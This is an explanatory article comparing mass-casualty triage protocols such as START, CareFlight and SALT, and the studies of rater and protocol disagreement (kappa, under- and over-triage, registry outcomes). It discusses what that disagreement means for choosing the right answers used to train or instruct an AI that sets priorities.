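# What disagreement among expert triage protocols implies for specifying AI priorities

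## How does disaster triage work, and how is disagreement measured?

Disaster triage is the sorting of casualties by priority when there is not enough care for everyone at once. Ambulance crews do it at the scene of a train crash, bombing or earthquake, often in well under a minute per person. They follow a triage protocol, a written procedure that assigns each casualty a priority category from a few observations. Clinicians ordinarily try to get the best outcome for each patient. In a disaster the goal shifts to the greatest good for the greatest number, as Lee explained in *Disaster and Mass Casualty Triage* (2010), and some patients wait or go without care for the sake of others.

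Triage has not always had that goal. The French military surgeon Dominique-Jean Larrey described in his memoirs of 1812 how he treated the most severely wounded first, without waiting for the battle to end. In 1846 the British surgeon John Wilson proposed starting with the men most likely to benefit from immediate treatment and putting off both the severely and the lightly wounded. In the First World War the United States gave priority to soldiers who could soon fight again. A man with a very severe wound would have been treated first under Larrey's rule and late under Wilson's, though we now call both triage.

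The same choice of goal comes up when an AI system allocates scarce help, or advises the people who do. Specifying an AI's objective means choosing what its training or instructions reward. A developer might train a model on past triage decisions and score it by how often it reproduces them, or might write a protocol into its instructions. Both methods need a source of right answers, and expert practice is the natural one. But experts have written many conflicting protocols. *Mass Casualty Triage* (Lerner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2008) identified nine. *Paediatric major incident triage* (Malik, Chernbumroong and colleagues, 2021) applied eleven to the records of the same injured children. *Accuracy and Timeliness of Prehospital Global Triage System Protocols in Mass Disasters* (Shaltout, Elbadri and colleagues, 2025), a review of earlier reviews, found none universally superior. A developer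 who wants an AI to do what the experts would do therefore needs to know how much the experts differ, and over what.

### Priority categories, under-triage and over-triage

Most protocols sort people into four or five categories, each with a colour that goes on a tag or a strip of tape:

- Immediate (red): the casualty needs care within minutes, or at most about an hour, to survive.
- Delayed (yellow): the injuries are serious and may threaten life, but the casualty should not get much worse over several hours.
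- Minimal (green): the injuries are minor. Crews also speak of the "walking wounded".
- Dead (black): the casualty does not breathe even after a responder has opened the airway.
- Expectant (grey, where a protocol has it): the casualty is alive but unlikely to survive with the resources available.

The first three descriptions follow CHEMM's *START Adult Triage Algorithm*, a reference text from the US health department. The last two categories are less settled. CHEMM labels the black tag "expectant" and recommends pain relief for these patients, whereas Lerner and colleagues list black in the same protocol as "deceased". Lee puts the dead and the dying under one black tag. The label matters for patients who are still breathing, and Lerner and colleagues wanted a separate grey tag so that crews could find the dying again if more help arrived. They meant the grey category to grow or shrink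 with the available resources. In their example, thirty victims with four ambulances present a different problem from thirty victims with sixteen, so the same injuries can be tagged grey at one scene and red at another.

A casualty can be placed in too low a category (under-triage) or too high a one (over-triage). Under-triage means a crew has missed a critical injury, while over-triage takes staff and equipment away from people who needed them more. *Mass Casualty Trauma Triage* (ASPR TRACIE, 2019), a paper from the US health department's advice centre for emergency planners, treats both errors as dangerous. Both terms depend on a reference standard, the criterion a study uses to define the correct category. In 2008 Lerner and colleagues could find no accepted standard. Malik and colleagues counted a child as truly immediate if the child had needed at least one of eight urgent procedures,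 such as a breathing tube within four hours of reaching hospital; many earlier studies had used an injury severity score instead.

Studies can report different under-triage and over-triage rates for the same results because they divide by different totals. Suppose that 20 of 100 casualties need immediate care, and that a protocol gives 30 people a red tag, 15 of them correctly. Malik and colleagues calculate under-triage as the share of people needing immediate care whom the protocol misses (5 of 20, or 25%) and over-triage as the share of red tags that are wrong (15 of 30, or 50%). Other researchers, including Mehralian, Pazokian and colleagues (2023) in *Development and validation of SALT Triage method*, divide both errors by everyone at the scene, which gives the same protocol 5% under-triage and 15% over-triage.

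### START

START stands for Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment. A fire department and a hospital in Newport Beach, California, developed it in 1983, according to an archived guide also titled *START Adult Triage Algorithm*. A responder goes through five checks in a fixed order and stops at the first one that determines the patient's category.

1. Walking. Anyone who can get up and walk to a collection point is minimal.
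2. Breathing. If a casualty is not breathing, the responder repositions the head once to open the airway. A casualty who then starts to breathe is immediate; one who does not is dead.
3. Breathing rate. More than 30 breaths a minute makes the casualty immediate.
4. Circulation. The responder presses on the skin and watches the colour come back. If that takes more than two seconds, the casualty is immediate. A revision of 1996 replaced this check with the pulse at the wrist, partly because the skin test works badly in the cold, and under the revision a missing pulse means immediate.
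5. Commands. A casualty who cannot follow a simple instruction is immediate. Everyone still left is delayed.

Yellow thus holds the people who cannot walk but have failed none of the other checks. *A translational triage research development tool*, a comparison of seven protocols, reduced almost every yellow criterion in all seven to this definition.

Lerner and colleagues, Malik and colleagues and CHEMM all set the breathing limit at 30 breaths a minute. So does San Mateo County Emergency Medical Services' *MCI Triage*, a START-type protocol from California that took effect in July 2026. ASPR TRACIE gives the limit as 40, which looks like a mistake. Someone who breathes 34 times a minute gets a red tag under the limit of 30 but would pass the breathing check under the limit of 40, and an AI using the ASPR TRACIE paper as its instructions would pass them too.

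### CareFlight

CareFlight is an Australian protocol from 2001 for adults and children. It differs from START mainly in that responders don't count breaths. Casualties who can walk are tagged green. For the rest, the responder checks whether the person obeys commands. If so, the responder feels for a pulse at the wrist and tags the person yellow if there is one, red if not. If the person does not obey, the responder opens the airway and tags the person red if they are breathing, black if not. According to the review *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents*, the procedure takes about 15 seconds. Lerner and colleagues describe a rival method whose designers put START at about 30 seconds.

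START calls the yellow category "delayed", while CareFlight calls yellow "urgent" and uses "delayed" for green. Anyone who merges records from the two protocols therefore has to match the categories by colour. From here on, "delayed" always means yellow.

### SALT

A US committee assembled SALT (Sort, Assess, Lifesaving interventions, Treatment and/or transport) from parts of existing protocols. SALT meets all 24 criteria that a later working group recommended for any US triage protocol, according to *National Implementation of the Model Uniform Core Criteria* (2014), by the federal committee on emergency medical services (FICEMS).

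SALT begins by sorting the whole crowd by voice. A responder tells everyone who can walk to go to a set place, then tells the others to wave. Their responses determine only the order in which responders examine them. Those who lie still or have an obvious threat to life, such as heavy bleeding, come first, followed by those who wave and then those who walk. Unlike START and CareFlight, SALT doesn't classify people as green just because they can walk, since some people walk on serious injuries.

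Before assigning a category, the responder gives whatever quick treatment might save the casualty's life. That can mean stopping major bleeding, opening the airway, giving a child two rescue breaths, releasing trapped air from the chest or injecting an antidote. The National Center for Disaster Medicine and Public Health's *Model Uniform Core Criteria for Mass Casualty Incident Triage*, a 2017 teaching guide, limits this to treatments that take less than a minute, use equipment already at hand and do not require the responder to stay with the casualty.

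Then comes the individual assessment. A casualty who is not breathing is dead. For everyone else the responder answers four yes-or-no questions:

- Does the person obey commands or make purposeful movements?
- Is there a pulse at the wrist or another outlying point?
- Is the person free of respiratory distress, that is, of visible trouble in breathing?
- Is any major bleeding under control?

If all four answers are yes, the responder decides whether the injuries are minor, which separates green from yellow. If any answer is no, the responder decides whether the person is likely to survive given current resources, which separates red from grey. Both decisions are matters of judgement, as SALT attaches no measurement to either. Lerner and colleagues foresaw that a junior responder might be reluctant to make the second decision, and advised tagging such casualties red until someone more experienced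 arrives.

Malik and colleagues coded START and CareFlight and ran them on stored vital signs. They left out SALT because the records don't contain its two judgements. Mehralian and colleagues tried to define these judgements in writing. For instance, they count a wound that needs only simple stitches as minor and a full-thickness burn over 80% of the body as fatal. Such definitions should make responders more consistent, but they also change the protocol. A patient with a burn that size is now classed as grey however many ambulances and burns beds are free, so the words "given current resources" no longer affect the decision. A developer who wanted to use SALT as an AI's objective would face the same trade-off between consistency and taking available resources into account.

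### One casualty under START, CareFlight and SALT

Take a woman who cannot walk. She breathes 34 times a minute, has a pulse at the wrist, obeys commands and has no major bleeding.

| Check | START | CareFlight | SALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | No, so go on | No, so go on | No, but she waves: examine her after those who lie still |
| Breathing | 34 a minute, above 30: stop | No count | Responder judges whether she is in distress |
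| Obeys commands | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| Wrist pulse | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| Category | Immediate | Delayed | Immediate or expectant if in distress; delayed or minimal if not |

START classifies her as immediate at the third check, without considering her pulse or responsiveness. CareFlight classifies her as delayed because of those two signs. Under SALT, her category depends on how her breathing looks. The Model Uniform Core Criteria rule out counting vital signs, so her breathing rate of 34 doesn't decide the category by itself. A responder who sees respiratory distress will almost certainly tag her red, since nothing else about her suggests that she is dying. One who sees a frightened woman breathing fast will tag her yellow, or green if her injuries seem minor.

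She belongs to the only group of adults that START and CareFlight colour differently when START uses the wrist pulse instead of the skin test. These adults cannot walk, breathe more than 30 times a minute, have a pulse and obey commands. START always gives them a higher priority than CareFlight does. On paper, the protocols therefore disagree only about how much weight to give fast breathing when the other signs are good.

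Breathing rate may not reveal much about a patient's condition. *Developing a translational triage research tool*, which put a merged protocol to a panel of experts, warns that shock and panic can speed up breathing and that counting breaths is hard amid noise and bad weather. It leans towards a quick look for respiratory distress, but concedes that this may take some medical training. ASPR TRACIE records a similar worry about START's reliance on breathing rate rather than effort. However, fast breathing can be an early sign of a chest injury, and a police officer with an hour's instruction can count breaths.

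Four of the seven protocols in *A translational triage research development tool* count breaths, but each sets different limits for a red tag. One has only an upper limit, at more than 30 breaths a minute. Another adds a lower limit of 10, a third uses more than 29 or fewer than 10, and the strictest uses 22 or more, or fewer than 12. The woman with 34 breaths a minute is red under all four, but at 24 she would be red only under the strictest.

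### Disagreement between raters and between protocols

Inter-protocol disagreement occurs when crews using different protocols observe a patient correctly and follow their protocols correctly but still assign different categories, as when a START crew tags the woman red and a CareFlight crew tags her yellow. Inter-rater disagreement occurs between people using the same protocol. For example, two responders may both use SALT, but only one of them sees respiratory distress.

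A numerical rule reduces disagreement between raters but does not eliminate it. Suppose a man breathes about 30 times a minute and two responders each count his breaths for fifteen seconds. One counts seven and the other eight. They multiply by four, get 28 and 32, and assign him different colours.

The two kinds of disagreement call for different remedies. Better training or sharper definitions can reduce disagreement between raters. Neither will resolve the conflict between START and CareFlight, because crews who applied each protocol more carefully would only reproduce the conflict more exactly. To resolve it, somebody has to choose a protocol or find evidence that favours one.

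The distinction also matters for an AI that learns from triage records. More records will help if the tags vary because raters slip at random, since the slips tend to cancel out. But if agencies follow different protocols, more records only show which protocol is most common. FICEMS cites a 2008 survey in which 34 of 40 responding US states said START, or its version for children, was mandatory or the most common choice locally. A model trained on pooled American records of that period would probably have learned to tag the woman red because START was popular, whether or not red was the better answer for her. The mix of protocols also shifts over time. Mayo Clinic's *SALT Mass Casualty Triage* chart presents SALT as START's replacement, while San Mateo County has stayed with the older approach.

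### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of casualties to whom two raters give the same category. It overstates how well they agree, because two people who handed out tags at random would sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the share of cases on which raters would match by chance, given how often each one assigns red, yellow and green. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement equal to chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

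Here is an invented example in which two raters, A and B, sort the same 100 casualties.

| | B: red | B: yellow | B: green | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: red | 15 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| A: yellow | 5 | 20 | 5 | 30 |
| A: green | 0 | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total for B | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |

The raters agree on the 15 + 20 + 45 = 80 casualties on the diagonal, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each rater uses red for 20% of casualties, so by chance both would choose red for 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 of them. The same calculation gives 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 for yellow and 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 for green. These add up to an expected agreement of 0.38. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.42 / 0.62, or about 0.68, which means the raters achieved roughly two thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance.

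Kappa depends on the mix of casualties as well as on the raters. Suppose the two raters again agree on 80 of 100 people, but at a scene where each tags 5 red, 10 yellow and 85 green. They would match on about 74% of casualties by chance, so kappa falls to about 0.25. Two studies may therefore have different kappas because their casualties differed, even if their raters were equally careful.

Several variants cover cases that the basic formula does not. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so red against yellow counts as a smaller disagreement than red against green. With half credit for neighbouring categories, the raters in the table score 0.76. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters, who need not be the same people for every casualty. Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead of agreement, handles any number of raters, allows missing ratings and can treat categories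 as unordered, ordered or numerical.

How closely raters seem to agree depends partly on the statistic used. *Development of an algorithm to aid triage decisions* compares the priorities physicians set for intensive care admission using their own judgement with those they set using an algorithm. Overall agreement was 0.51 without the algorithm and 0.61 with it. For the same priorities, an intraclass correlation, which treats priorities as points on a numerical scale, was 0.90 without the algorithm and 0.94 with it. A reader who saw only the intraclass correlations would think there was little disagreement. The study also reports kappa for each of the algorithm's four questions. The median was between 0.74 and 0.84 for three of them and 0.52 for the fourth, where the raters disagreed most.

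Researchers also use kappa to compare a protocol with a reference standard, and some describe the result as "interrater". *A novel laypeople mass-casualty assessment algorithm* does this in a test of three algorithms on 2,000 casualties. Its kappas, which ran from 0.47 to 0.57, measure how well each algorithm matched the correct category, not whether two people would apply it the same way.

Kappa doesn't show whether an error gave a casualty too low a priority (under-triage) or too high a one (over-triage), and this limit matters for any AI scored by it. In the same test, the three algorithms' kappa scores were within about a tenth of a point of one another, but their errors differed. The algorithm PRIOR under-triaged 5.5% of casualties and over-triaged 23.8%, while LACA, the new one for laypeople, under-triaged nearly three times as many (15.1%) and over-triaged 18.2%.

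## How often do trained raters disagree when they apply the same protocol?

When trained raters apply the same protocol to the same casualties, their agreement ranges from barely better than chance to almost perfect, with published kappas from 0.05 to above 0.94. Much of the difference comes from the kind of decision the protocol requires, but how well raters know the protocol and how clear-cut the cases are also matter. Nearly all the evidence comes from written cases, since researchers can't have dozens of ambulance crews examine the same patient.

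### Five protocols on the same 247 children

Fisher, Claudius and colleagues (2022), in *Inter-Rater Reliability and Agreement Among Mass-Casualty Incident Algorithms*, trained three raters on five protocols and had each rater use all five to sort the same children, who were under 14 and had come to one major trauma centre. The raters saw the ambulance crews' records but not what happened to the patients later. In total, 247 children received a full set of tags.

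Three of the protocols were START, CareFlight and SALT. For younger children the raters replaced START with its paediatric version, JumpSTART, which gives a red tag for fewer than 15 or more than 45 breaths a minute. The fourth was the Paediatric Triage Tape, a British tool whose limits for breathing and pulse depend on the child's height. The last was the Sacco Triage Method, which adds up points for breathing rate, pulse rate and movement and uses the total to assign a category.

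START/JumpSTART and CareFlight each reached a weighted kappa of 0.94 or higher. SALT had the lowest agreement of the five protocols. Its raters disagreed most about whether patients were green or yellow, a distinction that SALT leaves to judgement.

START/JumpSTART and CareFlight also had the highest agreement of any pair of protocols. Their checks are so similar that roughly this much agreement is to be expected, so it is only weak evidence that either protocol gives the right answer.

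The three raters also had an easier job than a crew at a crash. They all read the same recorded pulse and breathing rate, so they couldn't disagree about those values. The kappa of 0.94 measures how consistently people turn a given set of observations into a tag.

### SALT with 10, 100 and 1,000 victims

SALT requires responders to consider current resources, so its tags should depend on the size of the disaster. *Tabletop Application of SALT Triage to 10, 100, and 1000 Pediatric Victims* (2020) tested how this affects agreement. Three trained raters sorted 247 injured children under 14, again from a single trauma centre, three times, imagining each child first as one of 10 victims, then as one of 100, then as one of 1,000.

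| Imagined victims | Kappa between pairs of raters | Change in children tagged green |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 to 0.59 | |
| 100 | 0.13 to 0.36 | up 27.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 to 0.36 | up a further 7.0% |

The researchers had expected both the green and the expectant categories to grow, but only green did. This is odd if SALT is read literally, because its question about survival mentions resources and its question about minor injuries does not. The raters seem to have judged "minor" relative to the scene. A child with a broken forearm might deserve an ambulance when there are ten victims, but might reasonably wait until the next day when there are a thousand. It is less clear why the expectant category didn't grow. Perhaps few of the children were close to death, or the raters were unwilling to give up on a child who was still breathing.

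Scarcity can increase disagreement among raters because SALT doesn't specify how far to raise the limit for what counts as a minor injury. Suppose three raters score children's injuries from 0 to 10. When told there are ten victims, they count scores below 2, 2.5 and 3 respectively as minor, so they disagree only about children who score between 2 and 3. When told there are a hundred, they raise their limits to 3, 4.5 and 6, and disagree about every child who scores between 3 and 6. Each rater also has to guess the number of ambulances, the distance to hospitals and the length of the wait, because they can't work these out from the number of victims alone.

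The results fit that account fairly well. Most of the move into green came between 10 and 100 victims, and so did most of the fall in kappa. But part of that fall may be an artefact of the statistic, since kappa can drop when one category grows, even if raters agree on just as many children.

An AI applying SALT would also need these missing instructions. Its developer would have to specify what resources to assume when nobody has counted them, and how much more severe an injury can be and still count as minor when help is scarce.

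### A Swedish ambulance scale

The South African Triage Scale is a protocol for everyday emergencies. One Swedish region has used a modified version in its ambulances since 2018, with four levels: green, yellow, orange and red. A nurse works through three stages:

1. Add up a score from the vital signs, with extra points for poor mobility and for injury. The total gives a provisional colour.
2. Check a list of symptoms and signs that indicate urgency whatever the vital signs. A match can raise the colour.
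3. Raise the colour further if the patient seems sicker than the first two stages suggest.

Deshayes, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues (2026), in *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS*, gave 30 written cases to 34 of the region's ambulance nurses. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.60, below the 0.67 that researchers usually want before drawing cautious conclusions. The nurses were unanimous on three cases, but on nine their answers covered all four levels. With 34 nurses, though, a single stray answer can add a level.

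Agreement was no better on the distinction that matters most in practice, between urgent patients (orange or red) and non-urgent ones (green or yellow). Alpha was 0.47 for that split and 0.60 for all four levels, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because only the four-level alpha counts near misses as partial agreement.

In two cases, nearly all the nurses agreed on the first score and then disagreed at later stages. In the first case, 33 of the 34 reached green from the vital signs and one reached yellow. Nine nurses then picked a listed symptom that made the patient red, and the other 25 picked none. Thirteen used their own judgement to move the patient to a more urgent colour. The final ratings were 12 green, 5 yellow, 6 orange and 11 red. In the second case, all 34 nurses scored the patient green, but 16 then found a symptom on the list that meant orange and 18 did not.

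Nurses can overrule the scale at the third stage, and they did so in about a fifth of all assessments. Ignoring those changes raises alpha only to 0.62, so they explain only part of the disagreement. In the cases where nurses split most evenly over urgency, they diverged mainly at the symptom list. Even with a fixed list, a nurse has to decide whether a patient's complaint matches one on it.

The design probably exaggerated the disagreement somewhat. Deshayes and colleagues told the nurses that there were no correct answers, to encourage them to use their own judgement, and the nurses could not question the patient or ask a colleague. The design also partly explains the near-unanimity on vital signs, since the cases supplied the measurements and the researchers corrected obvious errors in addition.

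More experienced nurses were no more or less likely to call a patient urgent, and specialist training made no clear difference either. This rules out the explanation that nurses disagree because experienced and new nurses apply different standards, but experienced nurses may still agree more among themselves.

### Do countable signs explain the agreement?

These three studies suggest that raters agree when a protocol relies on things they can count or check, and disagree when it relies on their judgement. A larger exercise supports this only in part. In *Comparison of prehospital professional accuracy, speed, and interrater reliability* (2022), Cheng, Staats and colleagues had 107 ambulance and fire personnel near San Diego sort, on paper, 25 children from an imaginary bus crash. Each group was taught one method for an hour and kept a reference sheet. One group was given no protocol, only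 definitions of the four colours and instruction in judging how soon a child would need help.

| Method | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged | Median time for 25 children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacco | 89.3% | 2.1% | 8.6% | 10 min 53 s |
| START/JumpSTART | 80.3% | 8.6% | 11.1% | 5 min 39 s |
| No protocol | 77.3% | 15.8% | 7.0% | 5 min 0 s |
| CareFlight | 74.0% | 10.3% | 15.7% | 4 min 50 s |
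| SALT | 70.4% | 16.3% | 13.3% | 4 min 46 s |
| Paediatric Triage Tape | 67.8% | 6.4% | 25.8% | 7 min 43 s |

A participant's tag counted as "correct" if it matched the one a specialist physician had worked out from the same protocol, whether or not that tag was right for the child. The group without a protocol had no such reference tags, so Cheng and colleagues scored it against criteria based on patients' outcomes. Its 77.3% therefore can't be ranked against the other groups' scores.

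Raters were most consistent with the Sacco method, which consists almost entirely of numbers, and among the least consistent with SALT. Both results fit the pattern, but CareFlight's does not. Raters were as inconsistent with it as with SALT, although it uses only simple signs and had ranked near the top in Fisher and colleagues' study. The Paediatric Triage Tape is also hard to reconcile with the pattern, since people misapplied it more than any other method even though it relies on counted breaths and pulses.

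Several things may explain the result for CareFlight. Cheng and colleagues measured consistency by how much participants varied in their overall tendency to tag too high or too low. This differs from kappa because two people with the same tendency can still disagree about many individual children. Everyone in the START/JumpSTART group was a paramedic who already used that protocol at work, whereas a quarter of the CareFlight group had only basic training. CareFlight also doesn't adapt its test of whether a casualty obeys commands for babies, so participants may have had to invent their own version.

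The Sacco result also makes the method look better than it would at a real crash, where participants would have to count every child's pulse and breathing rate. In the study they read both off the page, and Sacco still took more than twice as long as SALT.

HMP Global Learning Network's *Triage is Broken* describes much less consistent results from an exercise in Pennsylvania in 2003 and 2004. Seventy teams of emergency personnel tagged the same 45 imaginary victims from cards that listed pulse, breathing rate and other signs. Standard START would have made 25 red and 20 yellow. The number of victims each team tagged red ranged from 4 to 44. Not every region used START, but even in the three that did, the range was 7 to 40. Some teams also used green and black tags, though no victim qualified for either under START.

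The teams then ranked the victims for transport. In one region with only three teams, one team put a victim first and the other two put the same victim last. One firefighter commented, "There are reds, and there are reds!" START gives no order within a colour, so not all of this disagreement can be attributed to the protocol.

The article acknowledges its writers' affiliation with the Sacco method, a rival to START, and takes its figures from an unpublished report that promoted the Sacco method. It gives the highest and lowest counts among 70 teams, but no kappa or typical spread. The exercise is therefore decent evidence that teams can make serious errors with START, but poor evidence of how often they do.

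Even so, it shows that countable signs produce agreement only if people apply the rule. START's rules use countable signs, and the numbers were on the cards, but most teams decided at least partly by discussion and personal judgement. The study attributes this to poor recall of a procedure that responders rarely use, and to a lack of confidence in it. The START/JumpSTART group in San Diego, which had just been taught the protocol and had a reference sheet, gave the protocol's answer four times in five. Software that runs START will always assign the same tag to the same numbers, so it would remove this source of disagreement.

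Judgements can be reliable. *Development and inter-rater reliability of a simple prehospital mobility score* reports a kappa of 0.84 between paramedics who rated the mobility of 251 patients in Denmark and the Faroe Islands. The Swedish nurses also rated mobility, and in several cases their answers were spread across all three options. The two scores differ, but the nurses also had only a written description, and Deshayes and colleagues suspect that mobility is easier to judge in person. Some of the disagreement in paper-based studies may therefore come from rating written descriptions instead of seeing patients.

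Some of the disagreement also comes from raters who give different answers when they judge the same case twice. *Triage capabilities of medical trainees in Ghana* tested 59 senior medical students and 43 junior doctors on 25 written cases with the South African Triage Scale. Unweighted kappa was only 0.28 for the students and 0.29 for the doctors. When the same person judged a case again, they chose exactly the same category 74% of the time, and two people can hardly be expected to match each other more often than that.

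Agreement also depends on the cases, and a study that uses mostly obvious ones will find high agreement under almost any protocol. Vicovaro, Mignemi and colleagues (2025), in *A new Bayesian method for the estimation of emergency nurses' thresholds*, played 15 recorded emergency calls to 21 nurses in Venice. Two senior nurses had already rated the urgency of each call from 0 to 10. After a statistical correction for how cautious each nurse was, all 21 agreed with the senior nurses on four calls, which they had rated 1, 9, 10 and 10, but only 29% agreed with them on one call rated 5.

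Raters tend to agree most when the signs are countable and already measured, the rule is fresh in their minds, and the case is not borderline. Removing any one of these conditions can lower agreement substantially.

### Reliable rules can give the wrong priority

Raters agree more when they use START/JumpSTART or CareFlight than when they use SALT, but greater agreement did not come with clearly greater accuracy in a study of 115 children at a trauma centre. *Comparing the Accuracy of Mass Casualty Triage Systems in a Pediatric Population* (Heffernan, Lerner and McKee, 2018) compared SALT, JumpSTART, CareFlight and Triage Sieve against an expert panel's definition of each category. The four protocols were right for 56% to 59% of the children and under-triaged 33% to 39%. With each protocol, the most common mistake was to tag a child green who should have been yellow.

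Raters using SALT disagreed most over that same boundary in Fisher and colleagues' study. Raters using JumpSTART and CareFlight hardly disagreed, but they were no better at putting children on the correct side of it, and they consistently misclassified many of the same kinds of patient.

A protocol can produce agreement among raters by ignoring information. Imagine a girl who walks away from a fire with serious burns. Three raters using CareFlight will all tag her green because she can walk. Three raters using SALT have to consider the burns, and one of them may decide that the injury is minor. The CareFlight raters have agreed only that she can walk, and they might well disagree too if asked whether she can wait for treatment.

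START would also give each child the same tag whether there were 10 victims or 1,000, so the size of a disaster could not make its raters disagree. But when SALT's raters could respond to scarcity, they moved many children into a lower category, which suggests that they thought scarcity was relevant. The Pennsylvania teams also said that in real emergencies they consider the victim's age, the type of injury, the chance of survival and the number of ambulances. START's checks include none of these. Its kappa is high partly because the procedure leaves out such considerations, and with them any disagreement about how to apply them.

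High agreement between expert labellers can mislead AI developers, who often treat it as a mark of good data. By that standard, they would prefer START or CareFlight tags to SALT tags. A model trained on START or CareFlight tags could reproduce them almost perfectly but would have learned the protocol's criteria and little about how the raters themselves would weigh a burned child against one who is breathing fast. Low agreement is no easier to interpret, since raters who share the same priorities can still read a case differently or make mistakes.

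## How often do protocols disagree, and can patient outcomes show which is right?

Correctly applied protocols can disagree about a large share of patients. When researchers ran ten protocols on the records of the same injured adults, one would have given a red tag to about 12% and another to about 42%. Patient outcomes can show how well each protocol predicts an event such as death or an emergency operation. But the protocol that best predicts one event may do worse on another, and outcomes can't show which event a red tag should predict.

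### The large registry comparisons

Cross and Cicero (2013), in *Head-to-Head Comparison of Disaster Triage Methods in Pediatric, Adult, and Geriatric Patients*, sorted 530,695 American trauma patients by six methods and checked who left hospital alive. They scored each method by its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it assigns a more serious category to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. Perfect prediction scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

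*Management of mass casualty incidents* (Suda, Franke and colleagues, 2025) collected the scores for a German clinical guideline. START, CareFlight and the New York Fire Department's protocol each scored 0.85, and Sacco scored 0.88. The Glasgow Coma Scale, a general measure of consciousness not designed for disaster triage, scored nearly as high, at 0.83.

Protocols with equal scores can make different errors. Of the patients whom CareFlight tagged dead, 41% survived, compared with about 10% for the other methods. All of these patients had ordinary hospital care, which a disaster might not allow, so access to care doesn't explain the difference between the methods.

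Malik, Chernbumroong and colleagues (2021), in *The BCD Triage Sieve outperforms all existing major incident triage tools*, used much the same method for adults as in their study of children. They coded ten protocols as software, which removed differences between raters, and ran them on the first vital signs that ambulance crews had recorded for 195,709 patients in England and Wales. They then checked the red tags against two outcomes: death in hospital, and need for at least one of eight urgent procedures, such as a breathing tube or emergency surgery.

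The table shows six of the ten protocols, applied to the 95,306 adults under 65. Sensitivity is the share of people who needed an urgent procedure and were tagged red by the protocol, out of all who needed one. The share tagged red is an estimate based on the published error rates.

| Protocol | Tagged red | Sensitivity for urgent procedures | AUC, urgent procedures | AUC, death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
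| RAMP | 12% | 39.4% | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| CareFlight | 13% | 43.3% | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| START | 17% | 53.7% | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| MSTART | 19% | 57.2% | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| BCD Sieve | 40% | 70.4% | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| MPTT | 42% | 49.9% | 0.55 | 0.46 |

RAMP, from a Colorado fire department, checks whether a patient can follow commands and has a wrist pulse. MSTART replaces the skin test in START with the wrist pulse. The BCD (Battlefield Casualty Drills) Sieve, from the British army, and the MPTT (Modified Physiological Triage Tool) both give a red tag for a moderately fast pulse or breathing rate, so they tag far more people red. MPTT would tag at least 30% of these adults red when RAMP would not.

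These results are also relevant to the woman who breathes 34 times a minute, since MSTART and CareFlight should differ only over patients like her. MSTART tagged 5% to 6% more of the adults red than CareFlight did. If those extra patients were all like her, the published rates imply that roughly 40% of them needed an urgent procedure, compared with 17% of all the adults under 65, and that about 4% died, compared with just under 3% overall. Fast breathing was therefore a strong sign that a patient needed a procedure, but only a weak sign of death. START's red tag for her looks right if red is for people who need a procedure soon, while CareFlight's yellow is easier to defend if red is for people likely to die in hospital.

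### Death and need for treatment

The patients who die and the patients who need an urgent procedure are largely different people. Of the 13,601 people who died in Malik and colleagues' full sample, only 2,839 (21%) were in the immediate category as defined by procedures, while 8,618 (63%) were in the delayed category. Half of all the patients were 65 or older, and most had fallen from less than two metres. Many of these deaths were therefore probably due to frailty or later complications that faster treatment at the scene would not have prevented.

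The opposite also happens. About 87% of the patients who needed an urgent procedure survived, no doubt often because they got it. Under a standard based on death, a red tag for any of these survivors counts as over-triage, even if the patient would have died without a breathing tube. Registries can't show what would have happened without treatment, which is what a triage officer most needs to know.

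The same problem arises with age. Suda and colleagues report a later study in which moving START's green patients over 75 up to yellow raised its AUC for death from 0.846 to 0.858. This confirms that older patients die more often from injuries that look minor, but not that seeing a doctor sooner would save them.

Many studies have used a third standard, the Injury Severity Score (ISS), which adds up the damage to the worst-injured parts of the body. A score above 15 usually counts as severe. In Malik and colleagues' sample, three quarters of the patients who scored above 15 had not needed an urgent procedure soon enough to count as immediate, while a third of those who did need one that soon scored 15 or less.

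Partly for this reason, the published accuracy of a single protocol can vary widely. START's sensitivity for immediate patients was 14% in one American hospital study and 100% after a Californian train crash, according to the review *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents*. The studies also covered different patients, so the choice of standard doesn't explain the whole difference.

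### Why MPTT scored worse than chance

MPTT predicted death slightly worse than guessing would, with an AUC of 0.46. It gave a red tag to 34% of the patients who died and 43% of those who survived.

MPTT also did badly at finding people who need life-saving procedures, which is what its developers designed it to do and so arguably a fairer test than death. It scored 0.55 where START scored 0.72. MPTT had looked better in its developers' own work. *Major incident triage and the implementation of a new triage tool* (Vassallo, Smith and Wallis, 2017) reports a sensitivity of 69.9% among British military casualties and 57.8% among civilians from the same national registry that Malik and colleagues used. The paper used vital signs from the hospital instead of the scene, and a different list of procedures.

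A coding decision may explain much of the poor result, though Malik and colleagues do not discuss this. They coded anyone who had received an advanced airway procedure at the scene, such as a breathing tube, as unable to breathe. Under eight of the ten protocols, responders open the airway of a casualty who isn't breathing, and the casualty can then still be tagged red. The paper lists no such step for MPTT or its close variant, MPTT-24. The software may have tagged patients with breathing tubes dead under these two protocols and red under the others. Those patients had all needed an urgent procedure by definition, and many probably died.

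The BCD Sieve provides some evidence for this explanation. Its limits for breathing and pulse are almost identical to MPTT-24's, and both protocols include a check of whether the casualty responds to a voice. Yet the BCD Sieve scored 0.73 for death and MPTT-24 only 0.47. The few patients who fall between the two sets of limits could hardly account for that gap. If the explanation is right, we can infer little from MPTT's score of 0.46 about how it would perform at a real disaster, where few casualties would have a breathing tube before triage.

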